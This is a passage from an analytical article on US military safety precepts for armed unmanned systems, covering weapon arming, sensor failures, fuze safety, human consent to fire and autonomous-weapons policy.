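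### A robot returns after an hour of silence

OSP-2 matters most when a vehicle returns. In 2007 the Department of Defense intended it to let anyone approaching the vehicle determine whether it was physically safe. Programmes were to define exclusion zones and address training for everyone who might encounter the vehicle. The 2021 explanation refers only to verification by a control entity, which may be software, and omits exclusion zones. The 2007 version is better here because a mechanic approaching the vehicle also needs to know its state.

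Take an invented example. An armed ground robot regains contact with its base after an hour of silence. It may have battle damage, chemical contamination or an unexploded shell caught in its gripper. The guides do not set out a complete procedure, but a crew following them could proceed like this:

1. The controller stops the robot outside the exclusion zone and orders the weapon safe, which the exception for "safer" modes allows. The crew moves people out of the line of fire and leaves the gun where it is, since a damaged turret may not stop where it should. Everyone assumes that the robot is armed, contaminated and carrying explosives.
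2. The controller requests the robot's actual status, including its position, weapon state and faults, and compares it with the last report before the silence. Any report from before contact resumed is only history.
3. The crew checks from outside. A second robot films the gun's safety lever, the hull and the gripper, and carries detectors for chemicals and radiation. The first robot's own sensors may not have registered what happened to it while it was out of sight.
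4. Suppose the console says the gun is safe, but the film shows the lever at "fire". Neither guide has a specific rule for conflicting reports, but OSP-2 implies an answer. Nobody has verified a safe state, so the robot remains unsafe. The crew can repeat the order and look again, but should not pick the more convenient report.
5. A bomb disposal technician in protective equipment approaches first, deals with the shell and makes the gun physically safe. Decontamination comes next, because hosing down the robot earlier could disturb the shell. Mechanics come last.

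Each hazard needs its own check, since unloading the gun does not remove nerve agent from the tracks. OSP-3 applies again when the mechanics switch the robot to maintenance mode and restart it. The robot may need a record of its last state to recover from a shutdown, but it should not resume that state. If it was armed when it lost power, it should start up with its weapon disabled.

This procedure is slow, and neither rule has an exception for urgency. A crew under fire may have to abandon or destroy the robot, or take a risk that the rules forbid.

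### When the sensors are wrong

Operators can verify a vehicle's state only if its designers gave them a way to observe it, and most of the evidence comes from sensors that may have failed in the same event that made the vehicle dangerous. The 2007 guide's glossary calls the worst case an "undetectable failure", in which no available method makes the operator aware that something has failed.

Software can misjudge a machine's state even when the sensors are working. Watchkeeper, an unarmed British Army surveillance drone, had to determine when it had landed so that it could start operating as a ground vehicle. According to the Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), the software began checking for a touchdown when laser altimeters measured a height of less than one metre. It then looked for the combination of vertical acceleration and nose movement that a landing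 normally produces. Once it registered the aircraft as on the ground, it moved the tail surfaces to push the nose down and give the front wheel grip.

On 16 October 2014 a Watchkeeper's system registered a landing while the aircraft was still on final approach and pitched it into the ground, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*. FlightGlobal's *Crashed Watchkeeper thought it had landed* reports that the crew had worried the laser altimeters would perform badly over a wet runway. They therefore selected an override that prevented the automatic safety checks from aborting the approach. If the computer detected an altimeter fault late in an approach under this override, it began checking for a landing at 20 metres instead of one, according to the Defence Safety Authority. Turbulence could then register as a touchdown during much more of the descent.

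The aircraft had a mechanical switch on its nose wheel, but only to keep the laser and radar from operating on the ground. The flight computer did not use it. An earlier prototype had a switch on the main landing gear, but the manufacturer, Thales, removed it because such switches had sometimes failed on the drone's predecessor and rough landing strips could damage them. These problems were a reasonable objection to relying on a switch alone, but a weaker reason not to use one as an additional check.

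Another Watchkeeper crashed in November 2015. *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (The Register, 2016) quotes Air Marshal Dick Garwood, head of the Defence Safety Authority, passing on the inquiry panel's warning that the landing logic "still carries an undefined safety risk". The panel wanted proof that no other conditions could produce a false touchdown. If an armed drone's weapon lock opened whenever the computer registered the aircraft as airborne, the same kind of error could open it in the hangar.

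Extra sensors help only if the system can use them to detect one another's errors. A Global Hawk broke up over California in June 2017, about 49 minutes after take-off, according to the US Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation RQ-4B, T/N 07-2029*. It carried four navigation units. Defense Daily's *Faulty Navigational Data Caused 2017 Global Hawk Crash* reports that two were on, as normal, and that one of these supplied false data, which the other did not detect. The aircraft rolled almost upside down and dived. The remaining two units appeared to be working but had been switched off after take-off, and the investigators found that this had contributed substantially to the loss.

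Duplicate sensors can also fail together. Janes reports that ice in an airspeed probe of another Watchkeeper disrupted its flight controls in February 2017, and the aircraft stalled. The Defence Safety Authority's description of Watchkeeper lists two such probes, of different makes. A second probe gives limited protection against ice because both fly through the same cold, wet air. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards that were supposed to be independent.

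In its 2021 guide, the Department of Defense recommends protections including an independent display of safety status and copies of safety data in separate areas of memory, which the system can compare. Comparing the copies will reveal corrupted memory but not a false reading, because every copy will contain it. A better check compares sensors that work on different physical principles, such as an electrical sensor and a camera pointed at the gun's safety lever. The electrical sensor should also be wired so that a broken connection reads as "unknown" and never as "safe".

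OSP-2 works fairly well for ground robots with bad sensors, because people can stay away from a robot for as long as its state is in doubt. OSP-3 has no equivalent precaution for aircraft, which have to keep flying while the operator or computer works out which instrument is right. Both the Watchkeeper and the Global Hawk crashed before anyone had worked this out.

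## Keeping the weapon unarmed until it is needed

Under OSP-4, crews should load and energise weapons as late as possible in the operational sequence, because doubts about a vehicle's state matter less if its weapon has had no power for most of the mission. Loading means putting the ammunition, missile or bomb in place, and energising means supplying power to the circuits that could set off the weapon. The 2007 glossary defines arming as completing every step needed to fire a weapon electrically except sending the fire signal.

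The rule also covers lasers and other hazardous devices, such as powerful radio emitters, which can injure a mechanic even when the vehicle carries no ammunition. Crewed aircraft already followed this practice, so in 2007 the Department of Defense advised programmes to use existing loading and arming areas. At an air base, for example, ground crews often complete the last arming steps near the runway, with the aircraft pointing away from people.

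The 2007 rule applied to weapons being "loaded and/or energized". The 2021 guide keeps that phrase in its explanation, but its summary list has only "loaded and energized". A crew that read only the list might think it could load a gun in the depot if it left the power off until later. The older phrase is safer, because a mechanical fault can fire a loaded gun that has no electrical power. The 2007 rule was also one of the softer rules, because the Department used "should" for late arming but "shall" for treating a system as unsafe until verified. It explained that the choice of word reflected the safety community's level of concern.

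### Fewer people near a live weapon, for less time

The rule is based on expected harm. If a live weapon has a roughly constant chance of firing by accident in any hour, that harm grows with the number of people in the danger area multiplied by the hours they spend there.

If six soldiers spend two hours preparing a ground robot whose gun is already live, they accumulate 12 person-hours of exposure. If one soldier instead energises the gun at the edge of the base and walks clear in three minutes, the exposure is 0.05 person-hours, 1/240 as much. If the operator energises it by radio after everybody has left the danger area, the preparation crew's exposure is zero.

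The chance of an accident varies, because a hidden fault may appear the moment the power comes on. Where the crew energises a weapon therefore matters as much as when. However, a crew that waits until it faces the enemy to power up a weapon for the first time will discover the weapon's defects there. Crews can reduce this risk by testing the sensors, motors and communications beforehand with the firing circuit disconnected.

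OSP-4 covers when to arm the weapon but not making it safe as early as possible afterwards, although the same reasoning applies when a vehicle returns. A separate design rule partly addresses this by requiring that people can make a recovered weapon safe and can tell that it is safe. The Department of Defense gives the example of an aircraft that tries to release a weapon and fails. The weapon has already received its commands when the aircraft returns, so late arming doesn't protect the ground crew. For reusable vehicles, the Department also wants the system to alert the operator to faults before reloading.

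### Cutting the power

People can forget an instruction to energise late. The 2007 guide backed the instruction with a design rule, DSP-4, under which the vehicle itself keeps power away from weapons, rocket motors, bomb racks and propulsion until as late as practical. While the power is cut off, an electrical short can't ignite a rocket motor. The rule also protects against bad information. In one of the guide's examples, a defensive weapon's radar detects a false image, and the weapon could release its energy in response if its power source isn't isolated.

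In 2021 the Department made power isolation part of a broader DSP-4, which covers any unintended release of hazardous energy. It now asks for "verifiable" measures to isolate the power, a useful addition because a switch stuck closed gives no protection and may look normal from outside. It also asks that the design prevent a munition from arming prematurely even if any or all of the electrical safety features fail, so the weapon also needs a non-electrical safeguard.

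The same rule bars AI from controlling these weapon and firing subsystems. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the precepts that let software consent to a shot under conditions an operator has set. The two are compatible if simple, testable components control the safety barriers, and complex software can request a shot but cannot remove a barrier itself.

Cutting electrical power to a firing circuit may not prevent an accident caused by a mechanical failure, which is what the South African investigators blamed when an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers in 2007. Keeping the ammunition out of the gun until everyone has left the line of fire would protect them whatever the fault, which is a good reason to apply OSP-4 to loading as well as to power.

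### Two messages for one weapon

The separate arm and fire messages described earlier are still needed once the power is available, to prevent a stray signal from using it. The Department of Defense covered these messages in their own design rule in 2007 and moved that rule into DSP-4 in 2021.

Requiring a separate action for each message protects against accidental firing. If an operator leans on the console and presses one control, the weapon receives only one of the two messages it needs to fire. The Department describes ground vehicles whose smoke grenades work this way, so that accidental contact with the fire control doesn't launch them.

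The messages must also come in the right order. A fire command that arrives before any arm command should have no effect, even if an arm command follows a moment later. Radio networks can deliver messages out of sequence, so the system should determine the order the controller issued them in, not just the order they arrived in.

The 2007 guide describes two ways a design could appear to comply and still fail. In one, the vehicle receives an arm command and then fires automatically. In the other, it has already selected a target and treats the arm command as permission to shoot. Either way, a single human action leads to a shot, because the second message requires no further human action.

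This is why the Department adds that "both messages should not originate" aboard the vehicle that carries the weapon. The examples support reading this as a requirement that at least one message come from outside the vehicle, though the phrase could also mean that neither may originate aboard. In one example, a drone uses satellite positioning to block arming until it is inside a selected area, and the fire command comes from a different source, so a fault in the drone's computer can't produce the whole sequence.

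Another of the guide's examples, a Navy weapon system with a mode called AUTO-SPECIAL, fits the rule badly. Once someone enables the mode, the system finds aircraft, determines which are threats, assigns weapons and engages, all without further human input. The guide doesn't explain which two messages this system receives or where they come from. Enabling the mode might count as one, but it is hard to identify a second that comes from outside the system. The 2021 explanation omits the example and doesn't address how a fully automatic defence could satisfy the rule.

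Each weapon or vehicle should also have a unique identifier and accept arming and firing commands only if they contain it. This stops a command meant for one vehicle from firing the weapon on another that receives it. It doesn't stop an unauthorised person from commanding a vehicle. In a test described in the 2007 guide, the controller of one ground vehicle logged in to a second vehicle and controlled it, although the second vehicle's own controller had never handed it over. Commands sent that way could have carried the correct identifier, so the system also needs to check who is sending them.

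An identifier in the command also does not help an operator who has mistaken the machine gun for the smoke grenades, unless the weapon sends its identifier back to the controller before firing, as the Department suggested in 2007.

### One failure in a million

The precepts contain no numbers, but an older standard for explosive munitions does. A fuze controls when a munition's main charge goes off and keeps it from going off during storage, handling and launch. *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024), a presentation from the US Army's fuze division, describes how fuze safety rules developed. Fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on one safety mechanism, but those of the Second World War had to sense two independent conditions in their environment before arming.

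The modern US requirements are in MIL-STD-1316. Its current edition, Revision F, dates from August 2017, and the Department revalidated it in February 2023 with *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F Notice 1* (2023). Work on Revision G has begun, according to the Army briefing *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems* (Ostar-Exel and Picinic, 2026). Redington gives the following limits for launched munitions.

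| Stage | Highest acceptable chance of arming too early | Highest acceptable chance of going off too early |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before leaving the launch tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before safe separation | 1 in 1,000 | As low as practical |

Safe separation is the point at which the munition is too far away to endanger the people who launched it. The limits on arming loosen after launch because a fuze has to arm at some point, and the munition is by then moving away from those people. *MIL-STD-1316E*, the previous edition, had the same strictest limit of one failure in a million fuzes before the arming sequence begins.

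Engineers cannot confirm such a figure by testing alone, because they would need about three million trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. They therefore use fault tree analysis, in which they draw the combinations of faults that could lead to an accident, assign each fault a probability and calculate the probability of the accident. When several independent faults must all occur, their probabilities multiply, so each additional barrier makes the accident much less likely.

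The result is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it. Redington advises analysts to distrust calculations that depend on probabilities below one in a trillion, and says the main purpose of the analysis is to show that no single fault can defeat the design. Unexpected failures still occur, and in one case from Redington's 40-year career, certified components failed because somebody had marked them "pass".

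Redington's treatment of software is particularly relevant to drones. If the software behind a trigger is too complex to analyse, engineers can assume that it will fail every time, then show that an independent barrier with a low enough failure rate still keeps the munition safe. This only works if the software cannot affect the barrier, which is the best argument for keeping AI out of the arming process.

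The fuze limit does not cover machine guns firing solid bullets, which have no fuzes. It applies to each munition, not to a whole arsenal, so an army that bought a million drone munitions exactly at the limit should expect about one to arm or go off before launch. The chance of at least one such failure would be 63%.

### When two faults have one cause

The two-message rule relies on the same multiplication as the fault tree, so its value depends on whether the messages really are independent. Suppose that a false arm message and a false fire message each appear with probability *p* during a mission. If the faults have nothing to do with each other, the chance of both is *p* × *p*. Now suppose that a fraction *b* of the faults have a cause that produces both messages together. The chance of an accidental shot becomes approximately:

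*p*² + *bp*

Suppose *p* = 0.0001, or 100 in a million, and *b* = 0.05, meaning one fault in twenty is shared. These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values. The table also shows what happens if the designers try different improvements.

| Design | Independent faults, per million missions | Shared faults, per million missions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two messages, no shared faults | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
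| Two messages, 5% shared | 0.01 | 5 | 5.01 |
| Two messages, 5% shared, each fault half as likely | 0.0025 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Three messages, 5% shared by all three | 0.000001 | 5 | 5 |
| Two messages, 1% shared | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 |

If 5% of faults are shared, an accidental shot is about 500 times more likely than simple multiplication suggests. Its probability is five times higher than one in a million, whereas with fully independent faults it would be 100 times lower. Adding a third message barely changes this probability, because a shared fault would send that message too. Reducing the shared fraction from 5% to 1% lowers the risk far more.

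Designers can easily build in a common cause of failure. The same software may generate both the arm and fire messages, or one failing power supply may disturb both circuits. People can also be a common cause. An operator who has practised pressing "arm" and "fire" in one quick movement no longer makes two separate decisions, even though the console records two actions. An intruder who gains control of the station can deliberately send both messages, a risk that calculations about random faults do not cover.

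*MIL-STD-1901A*, which covers the ignition of rocket motors, requires that ignition systems not be susceptible to common-mode failures, in which several parts fail in the same way. Precept DSP-10 is weaker, since it asks designers to *minimise* common-cause failures that lead to serious or high risks. It also calls for at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent a launch by itself.

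The 2007 version of DSP-10 described tolerance of two faults as a requirement of the Pentagon's system safety standard, and gave the example of an armed vehicle that fires only after three independent actions. The 2021 example no longer specifies the number of actions. A system that relies on two messages alone can tolerate one false message but not two. To tolerate two faults, it needs a third barrier, which power isolation can provide if the fault that produces a false message doesn't also restore the power.

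### Weapons that have to be ready

The phrase "as late as possible" leaves room for interpretation. In 2007 the Department of Defense acknowledged that some forces would need weapons ready for combat as soon as possible while others would not, and told programmes to understand the intended use before designing the weapon. *MIL-STD-1901A* also calls for delaying arming as long as possible "within operational constraints", which a programme could cite to keep a weapon armed for weeks.

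Keeping a weapon unarmed often delays its use less than it might seem, because most of the delay comes from things other than the firing circuit. A hypothetical robot guarding a gate could have its engine running, its sensors on and its gun loaded, with only the firing power disconnected. If the sensors give 20 seconds' warning of an attack, and the operator needs eight seconds to decide and two to connect the power, ten seconds remain, so keeping the power connected throughout a quiet night would gain nothing. If the warning is only five seconds, the operator can't decide in time even with the power connected, and the question is whether software may fire without a fresh human decision. The loaded gun is still a hazard with its firing power disconnected, so the crew would also have to keep people out of its line of fire.

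Jamming is a harder problem, because an arm command sent by radio at the last minute may never arrive, and the drone then reaches its target unable to attack. This gives crews a strong reason to arm the drone before take-off, when they are standing next to it. With the satellite-positioning block, the operator could give the arm command early, and the drone would not arm until it reached the selected area. However, the enemy may also jam or falsify satellite signals. If the drone stays unarmed when its position is unknown, jamming makes the mission fail but does not endanger the crew. A false position is worse, because it could let the drone arm in the wrong place.

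### Cheap drones armed in the field

Small attack drones pose another problem for the rule. Soldiers may fit the munition by hand shortly before launch, which fully complies with OSP-4. But they are then doing the most delicate job close to the enemy, in a hurry, with several people nearby. Fitting the munition in a quiet workshop might expose fewer people to a mistake, although somebody would then have to carry a loaded drone forward. The better choice depends on how dangerous the munition is when loaded but unpowered, which a requirement to act "late" doesn't take into account.

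Traditional fuze safety also suits these drones poorly. The violent acceleration of a gun or rocket launch is a clear sign that the munition has left the people who fired it. A small drone takes off gently, and the forces on its munition in flight may be much like those of a ride in a truck. Unlike an artillery shell, a drone can also come back with its munition unused, so the fuze may have to return to a safe condition after arming.

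A July 2025 memorandum on drones from the US defence secretary called for the armed forces to "accelerate, streamline, and standardize safe weaponization", and for faster decisions by the boards that review weapons safety. A briefing by Ostar-Exel and Picinic lists a new guideline, JOTP-057, with safety criteria for remotely controlled fuzes on lethal drones, including fuzes that crews can recover. A matching NATO standard was due for ratification in September 2026. The briefing presents some of the guidance for drones as optional, depending on whether it applies, while mandatory fuze requirements still come from MIL-STD-1316. A document on how to carry out fault tree analysis was still in preparation two years after Redington noted that no single standard explained the method well.

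A standard connection between any drone and any munition is less advanced. Troops increasingly want modular payloads that they can attach to different vehicles at the front, and in August 2026 officials were still discussing how to provide them safely. The briefing describes no finished interface. A good one could include the identifier, the weapon's reported status and the two separate messages, so that soldiers wouldn't have to improvise them in the field. But one error in a shared interface could defeat the safeguards across a whole fleet, so its designers would need to keep at least one barrier inside the munition that no message from the drone can remove by itself.

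## Who may consent to fire

A weapon that has power still needs consent to fire. OSP-8 allows that consent to come from a human, or from the control entity under criteria that an operator has set or verified. Because a control entity may be software, OSP-8 permits a weapon to fire when no person knows it is about to.

The software checks whether certain conditions hold and fires if they do. "Consent" is an odd word for this. The operator gave the real consent earlier by approving the conditions, and so consented to a rule that may produce one shot, several or none.

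### What the second branch permits

The Department of Defense gives four examples of criteria: a location, a time, an event and a successful change of state. An operator might let a drone fire between 14:00 and 14:30, inside a square two kilometres wide, once the drone has confirmed its position. None of these conditions describes a target, so a drone that followed only them could attack a bus that drove into the square at 14:10. OSP-8 is therefore safe only when combined with a rule about targets, which DSP-14 supplies.

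The Department also lets the launch count as authorisation to fire. In one of its two examples, the launch sequence is a checkpoint and therefore authorises the attack. In the other, the vehicle launches first and a human consents to fire later. The first example makes sense for a weapon sent against something a person has already located, but less sense for a weapon that has to search. The glossary defines a deterministic checkpoint as a point at which a person or software can review what the system plans to do, and a weapon that has found nothing yet has no planned attack to review.

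The explanation of the rule is also unclear about when the criteria must be ready. One passage requires them before the weapon fires, and another before "weapon launch/release". For a drone that carries missiles, these may be the same moment. For a one-way drone, which is itself the weapon, the second wording sets the deadline at take-off and seems to rule out new criteria in flight. Allowing changes while the link lasts would be safer, because the criteria could then reflect newer information.

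A 2018 draft of the rule, which Fornoff presented, required criteria "established by the operator". The 2021 version accepts criteria that the operator has "established or verified". The change suits military staffs, where planners often write instructions that others carry out. But it also allows an operator to approve criteria written by software, and that approval is no safeguard if the operator can't understand them. For example, the Global Hawk that left the runway in 1999 was following a plan that software had written in hexadecimal, which is hard for people to read.

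### From "authorized entity" to human command

Under the 2007 guide, approval by the "authorized entity" didn't guarantee that a person had approved anything, because the entity could be a machine.

The team preparing the revision treated this as a serious defect. *Advancing System Safety Precepts for Unmanned Systems* (Demmick, 2015), a presentation from the US Navy's weapons safety office, listed it as one of six critical gaps. The existing guidance allowed autonomous systems to take over any function and did not ensure that a human was in the loop at any level. Demmick wanted human judgement to be "appropriate and meaningful", citing Pentagon policy and discussions at the United Nations. Another version of the list, from NDIA, the US defence industry association, has "Human Control" where Demmick's has "human judgment".

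The 2021 operating rule requires consent and does not use the terms "judgement" or "control". Judgement implies that a person weighs the situation, and control implies that the person can influence what happens next. An operator can consent by pressing a button while exercising little judgement or control.

The revision closed much of the gap. The commander must now be human, a human must consent to the start of a mission, and the managing office must ensure that the machine can't override an authorised person. But the second branch leaves part of it open for individual shots. The Department states that it prefers human command over firing decisions but does not say when a programme may choose otherwise.

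### Which targets a machine may attack

Under DSP-14, autonomy should select and engage only targets that an authorised human has predefined. The 2018 draft used "shall". In 2021 the Department softened this to "should" but added the requirement that the human be authorised.

"Predefined" could mean one particular tank that a person has seen, or any tank of a certain type. The Department's explanation mentions both "individual targets" and "specific target groups", so it seems to allow either. If a person has defined only a type, the machine decides which vehicle to destroy.

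The rule is stricter for human targets. An algorithm may recommend them, but the operator must make the final decision before the system attacks anyone. A weapon that selects human targets by itself needs senior-level review.

Another line in the explanation, which applies to all targets, calls for the operator to validate any autonomously selected target before the system attacks it. If this means validating each target as it comes up, software can never use the second branch of OSP-8 to attack something it found by itself. The two rules are compatible if validation can include approving a type of target in advance. The Department should settle which reading is correct, because the answer determines whether programmes build weapons that need the operator's approval before each attack.

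DSP-14 also limits what the weapon may do when something fails:

- If communications fail, the weapon should attack only targets that a human has already selected, and each authorisation should expire after a time that suits the mission.
- If a critical fault could affect the safety of an attack, the weapon should not select or engage targets autonomously.
- If the system detects a fault in its target classification, it should alert the operator and attack nothing autonomously, including target groups configured in advance.

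The last limit applies only to faults that the system detects, so it does not apply when a classifier mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle with high confidence and raises no alarm.

Under DSP-6, the rule on friendly and unintended targets, the control entity should validate the target group and get permission from the command authority before firing. When no operator can watch, design features must prevent the weapon from attacking the wrong group. The rule relies most on the design in these cases, but the Department doesn't explain how to meet this requirement.

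Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons covers more kinds of failure than DSP-6 does. Its definition of an "unintended engagement", quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, includes harm to people or objects that operators did not mean to attack, as well as unacceptable collateral damage. Suppose a drone destroys the rocket launcher it was sent to attack and also a clinic next door. Under the policy, this is an unintended engagement if the damage to the clinic was unacceptable. But the drone's builders could argue that they had satisfied DSP-6, because the drone attacked its intended target. Designers would do better to work from the policy's definition.

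### Can AI decide to fire?

Two passages in the 2021 guide seem to forbid what OSP-8 allows. The explanation of OSP-6, the rule on telling operators when autonomous behaviours are in use, states that engaging and firing functions "should not be AI controlled", and DSP-4 bars AI from controlling weapon and firing subsystems. Yet under OSP-8, the operator is to set the starting conditions for any AI behaviour before the weapon's release, and OSP-6 itself lists target engagement among the phases in which the operator should know about autonomous behaviour.

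One way to reconcile these passages is to assume that the software giving consent isn't AI. The Department's glossary classes software as AI if it shows traits such as recognising patterns, learning or planning. A program that compares a drone's position with a square on a map could therefore give consent, because it has none of these traits, but one that recognises tanks in video could not. On this reading, the second branch would cover only fairly simple weapons, and not drones that find targets by their appearance.

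The other reading separates the recommendation from the release. AI identifies a target, and a simple, testable program checks the recommendation against the operator's criteria before releasing the weapon. This reading is more plausible because, under DSP-14, autonomy is expected to select and engage targets, and because the same division of labour makes sense of DSP-4.

Keeping AI away from the firing circuit helps prevent accidental shots but does almost nothing to prevent mistaken identity. The simple program that controls the circuit can check the drone's position, the time and whether "tank" is on the list of permitted targets, but it can't check whether the object is a tank. If the AI labels a bus as a tank, the program receives a permitted label and releases the weapon, as it was designed to. To prevent such mistakes, the system needs independent evidence about the target, from a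 different kind of sensor or from a person.

### Three weapons and three delays

How much the operator's consent is worth depends partly on how long it has to last. The table compares three invented cases.

| | Missile fired by a remote operator | Drone searching a preset area | Defensive gun under supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the human approves | An attack on a vehicle visible on the screen | Attacks on a type of vehicle in a marked area | Attacks on incoming missiles during a watch |
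| Time from approval to impact | 30 seconds | Up to 2 hours | Up to 8 hours |
| Who selects the particular target | The operator | Software | Software |
| Branch of OSP-8 | Human consent | Preset criteria | Preset criteria |
| Chance to reconsider | Brief, if the missile can be diverted | While the link lasts | A few seconds for each target |

A person walking at 5 km/h covers about 40 metres in 30 seconds. That is enough to walk into the blast, but the operator can see the surroundings and allow for it. In two hours the same person covers 10 kilometres, so the operator who approved the search can't know who will be near the vehicle when the drone attacks it, and can only estimate this from the type of location.

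The operator stays at the console and can forbid each shot, which makes the gun's eight hours less alarming than they look, but there may be very little time to object. Suppose a missile approaches at 300 metres per second, the radar detects it at 6 kilometres and the gun must open fire at 2 kilometres. The missile covers those 4 kilometres in about 13 seconds. If the system takes five seconds to classify it, the operator has about eight seconds to object. If four missiles arrive together, the operator has about two seconds for each. The operator can switch the gun off if it behaves strangely, but can hardly judge every target. Inadequate training makes this harder still, as it did for the Patriot crews of 2003.

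The gun is still easier to justify than the searching drone. Few harmless objects fly at a warship at 300 metres per second, so a simple rule about speed and direction prevents most mistakes, provided the crew keeps the gun off when friendly aircraft are nearby. A drone searching for military trucks is more likely to pick the wrong target, because many harmless objects look like them.

A long delay is also less of a problem if a person has chosen the particular target. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Pentagon's policy before its 2023 revision did not count "fire-and-forget" bombs as autonomous weapons. Nor did it count loitering munitions, which can circle before they attack, if they were waiting to strike a target that a person had selected. A munition that circled for three hours before hitting one particular bridge would thus fall outside the category, even though the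 person who chose the bridge would not know who would be crossing it.

Designers can make consent given well in advance safer by limiting what it covers. The Department of Defense recommends limiting how long an autonomous function that affects safety may run, where it may operate and how it may move the vehicle. Limiting the number of attacks would also help. If a drone carrying four missiles misidentifies a type of vehicle, it may make the same mistake four times. With a limit of one attack, a person could check the result before consenting to another.

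### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on the subject is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in November 2012 and replaced in January 2023 with a new version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets after activation "without further intervention by an operator". According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the definition includes weapons whose operators can override them, so the supervised gun is an autonomous weapon.

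The directive's best-known requirement is that a weapon's design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate it. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, points out that the directive has never made clear what level is appropriate. The directive also doesn't require a human in the loop, a phrase that appears nowhere in the 2012 version, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation.

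There is a case for leaving the phrase open. Eight seconds of supervision might be appropriate for a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea and grossly inadequate for an attack in a town, and no single definition would suit both. But without a definition, nobody can point to a design that plainly fails the requirement. The requirement also concerns what the design *allows*, so a weapon could meet it even if its operators approved every recommendation without thinking.

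*DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official news article, reports that people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons have a separate duty to take appropriate care and to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the rules of engagement and weapon system safety rules. The policy on human judgement therefore includes safety rules, though this doesn't make every precept an order.

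According to Lawfare, the directive neither bans nor permits any particular type of autonomous weapon, and only determines which ones need extra review. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, said the same to Breaking Defense (2023) and called the revision "not a major policy change". Many people have nonetheless believed that the directive bans autonomous weapons. A former member of Horowitz's office wrote in War on the Rocks that people had misread the original in opposite ways. Campaigners seemed to think the Pentagon was secretly stockpiling killer robots, while many Pentagon officials thought autonomous weapons were prohibited.

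### The senior review

Senior defence officials carry out the extra review. The 2012 directive exempted several kinds of weapon, including supervised systems that defended crewed bases and vehicles and did not select people as targets. An attack drone that selected its own targets and could kill people would have needed the review.

There is very little evidence of how the review works in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions, or officials had used their power to waive the review for urgent military need. The 2023 revision created a working group to run the reviews, but DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon kept quiet about any that had taken place. Outsiders therefore can't tell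 whether the review has ever stopped or changed a weapon.

In the safety guide, both OSP-8 and DSP-14 require firing criteria to comply with paragraph 4.c of the directive, unless the system has passed a senior review under paragraph 4.d. Those paragraphs are in the 2012 directive, which the 2023 version cancelled. The new version numbers its sections from 1.1, so the guide's references no longer match it. An engineer using the guide has to find the corresponding passages in the current directive and check whether the conditions have changed.

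The references will probably go out of date again. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No updated text seems to have become public by early December. A safety guide that referred to "the current policy on senior review" would stay usable through these revisions, although readers would have to look the policy up.

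The memorandum emphasises speed and the chain of command. It directs the Pentagon to keep AI systems under commanders' authority and holds those commanders accountable, but it doesn't repeat the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgement. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and take corrective action as needed. A drone that has lost its link probably wouldn't meet that definition, since nobody can monitor or correct it.

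### The Senate committee's text

The Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time, and some members of Congress want to put its main requirements into law. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence policy bill for fiscal year 2027. The table compares the bill's main provisions, as reported in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), with the safety precepts.

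| Provision in the committee's text | Nearest precept | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgement, and commanders and operators can exercise ultimate responsibility for the use of force | OSP-8 | Puts the directive's phrase into law |
| Systems allow supervision by human operators | OSP-6, DSP-6 | Makes supervision a general design requirement |
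| Systems include ways to intervene or stop, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control | OSP-9, OSP-10 | Turns recommended abilities into legal requirements |
| Controllers receive adequate monitoring data | OSP-1, DSP-3 | Gives legal force to existing guidance |
| Systems keep records of the data and logic used to select targets | No operating rule | Helps investigators learn why a weapon attacked |
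| Systems comply with international law, treaties, rules of engagement and Pentagon policy | DSP-14, in part | Mostly restates existing duties |
| The Pentagon keeps the review process from the 2023 directive | OSP-8, DSP-14 | Prevents the Pentagon from abolishing the review by itself |
| Systems meet set criteria for verification, validation, testing and evaluation | PSP-9, in part | Makes the Pentagon's operational test office check performance against adaptive enemies |
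| AI and autonomy may not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | None | Creates an absolute ban |

The text would also set up a repository for incidents and near misses. The committee, which was not trying to stop autonomous weapons, recommended a new command for robotics and autonomous systems and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The provision on records could matter most for OSP-8. If software fires under preset criteria, investigators need to know what the criteria were, what the sensors recorded and how the software determined that the sensor data met the criteria. Without those records, they can't tell whether the fault lay in the operator's criteria or in how the machine applied them.

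The provision on supervision is unclear about whether a drone "allows" supervision if it can be supervised while its link works but keeps attacking when jamming cuts the link. The answer would determine how much the law restricts the weapons that armies most want to make autonomous.

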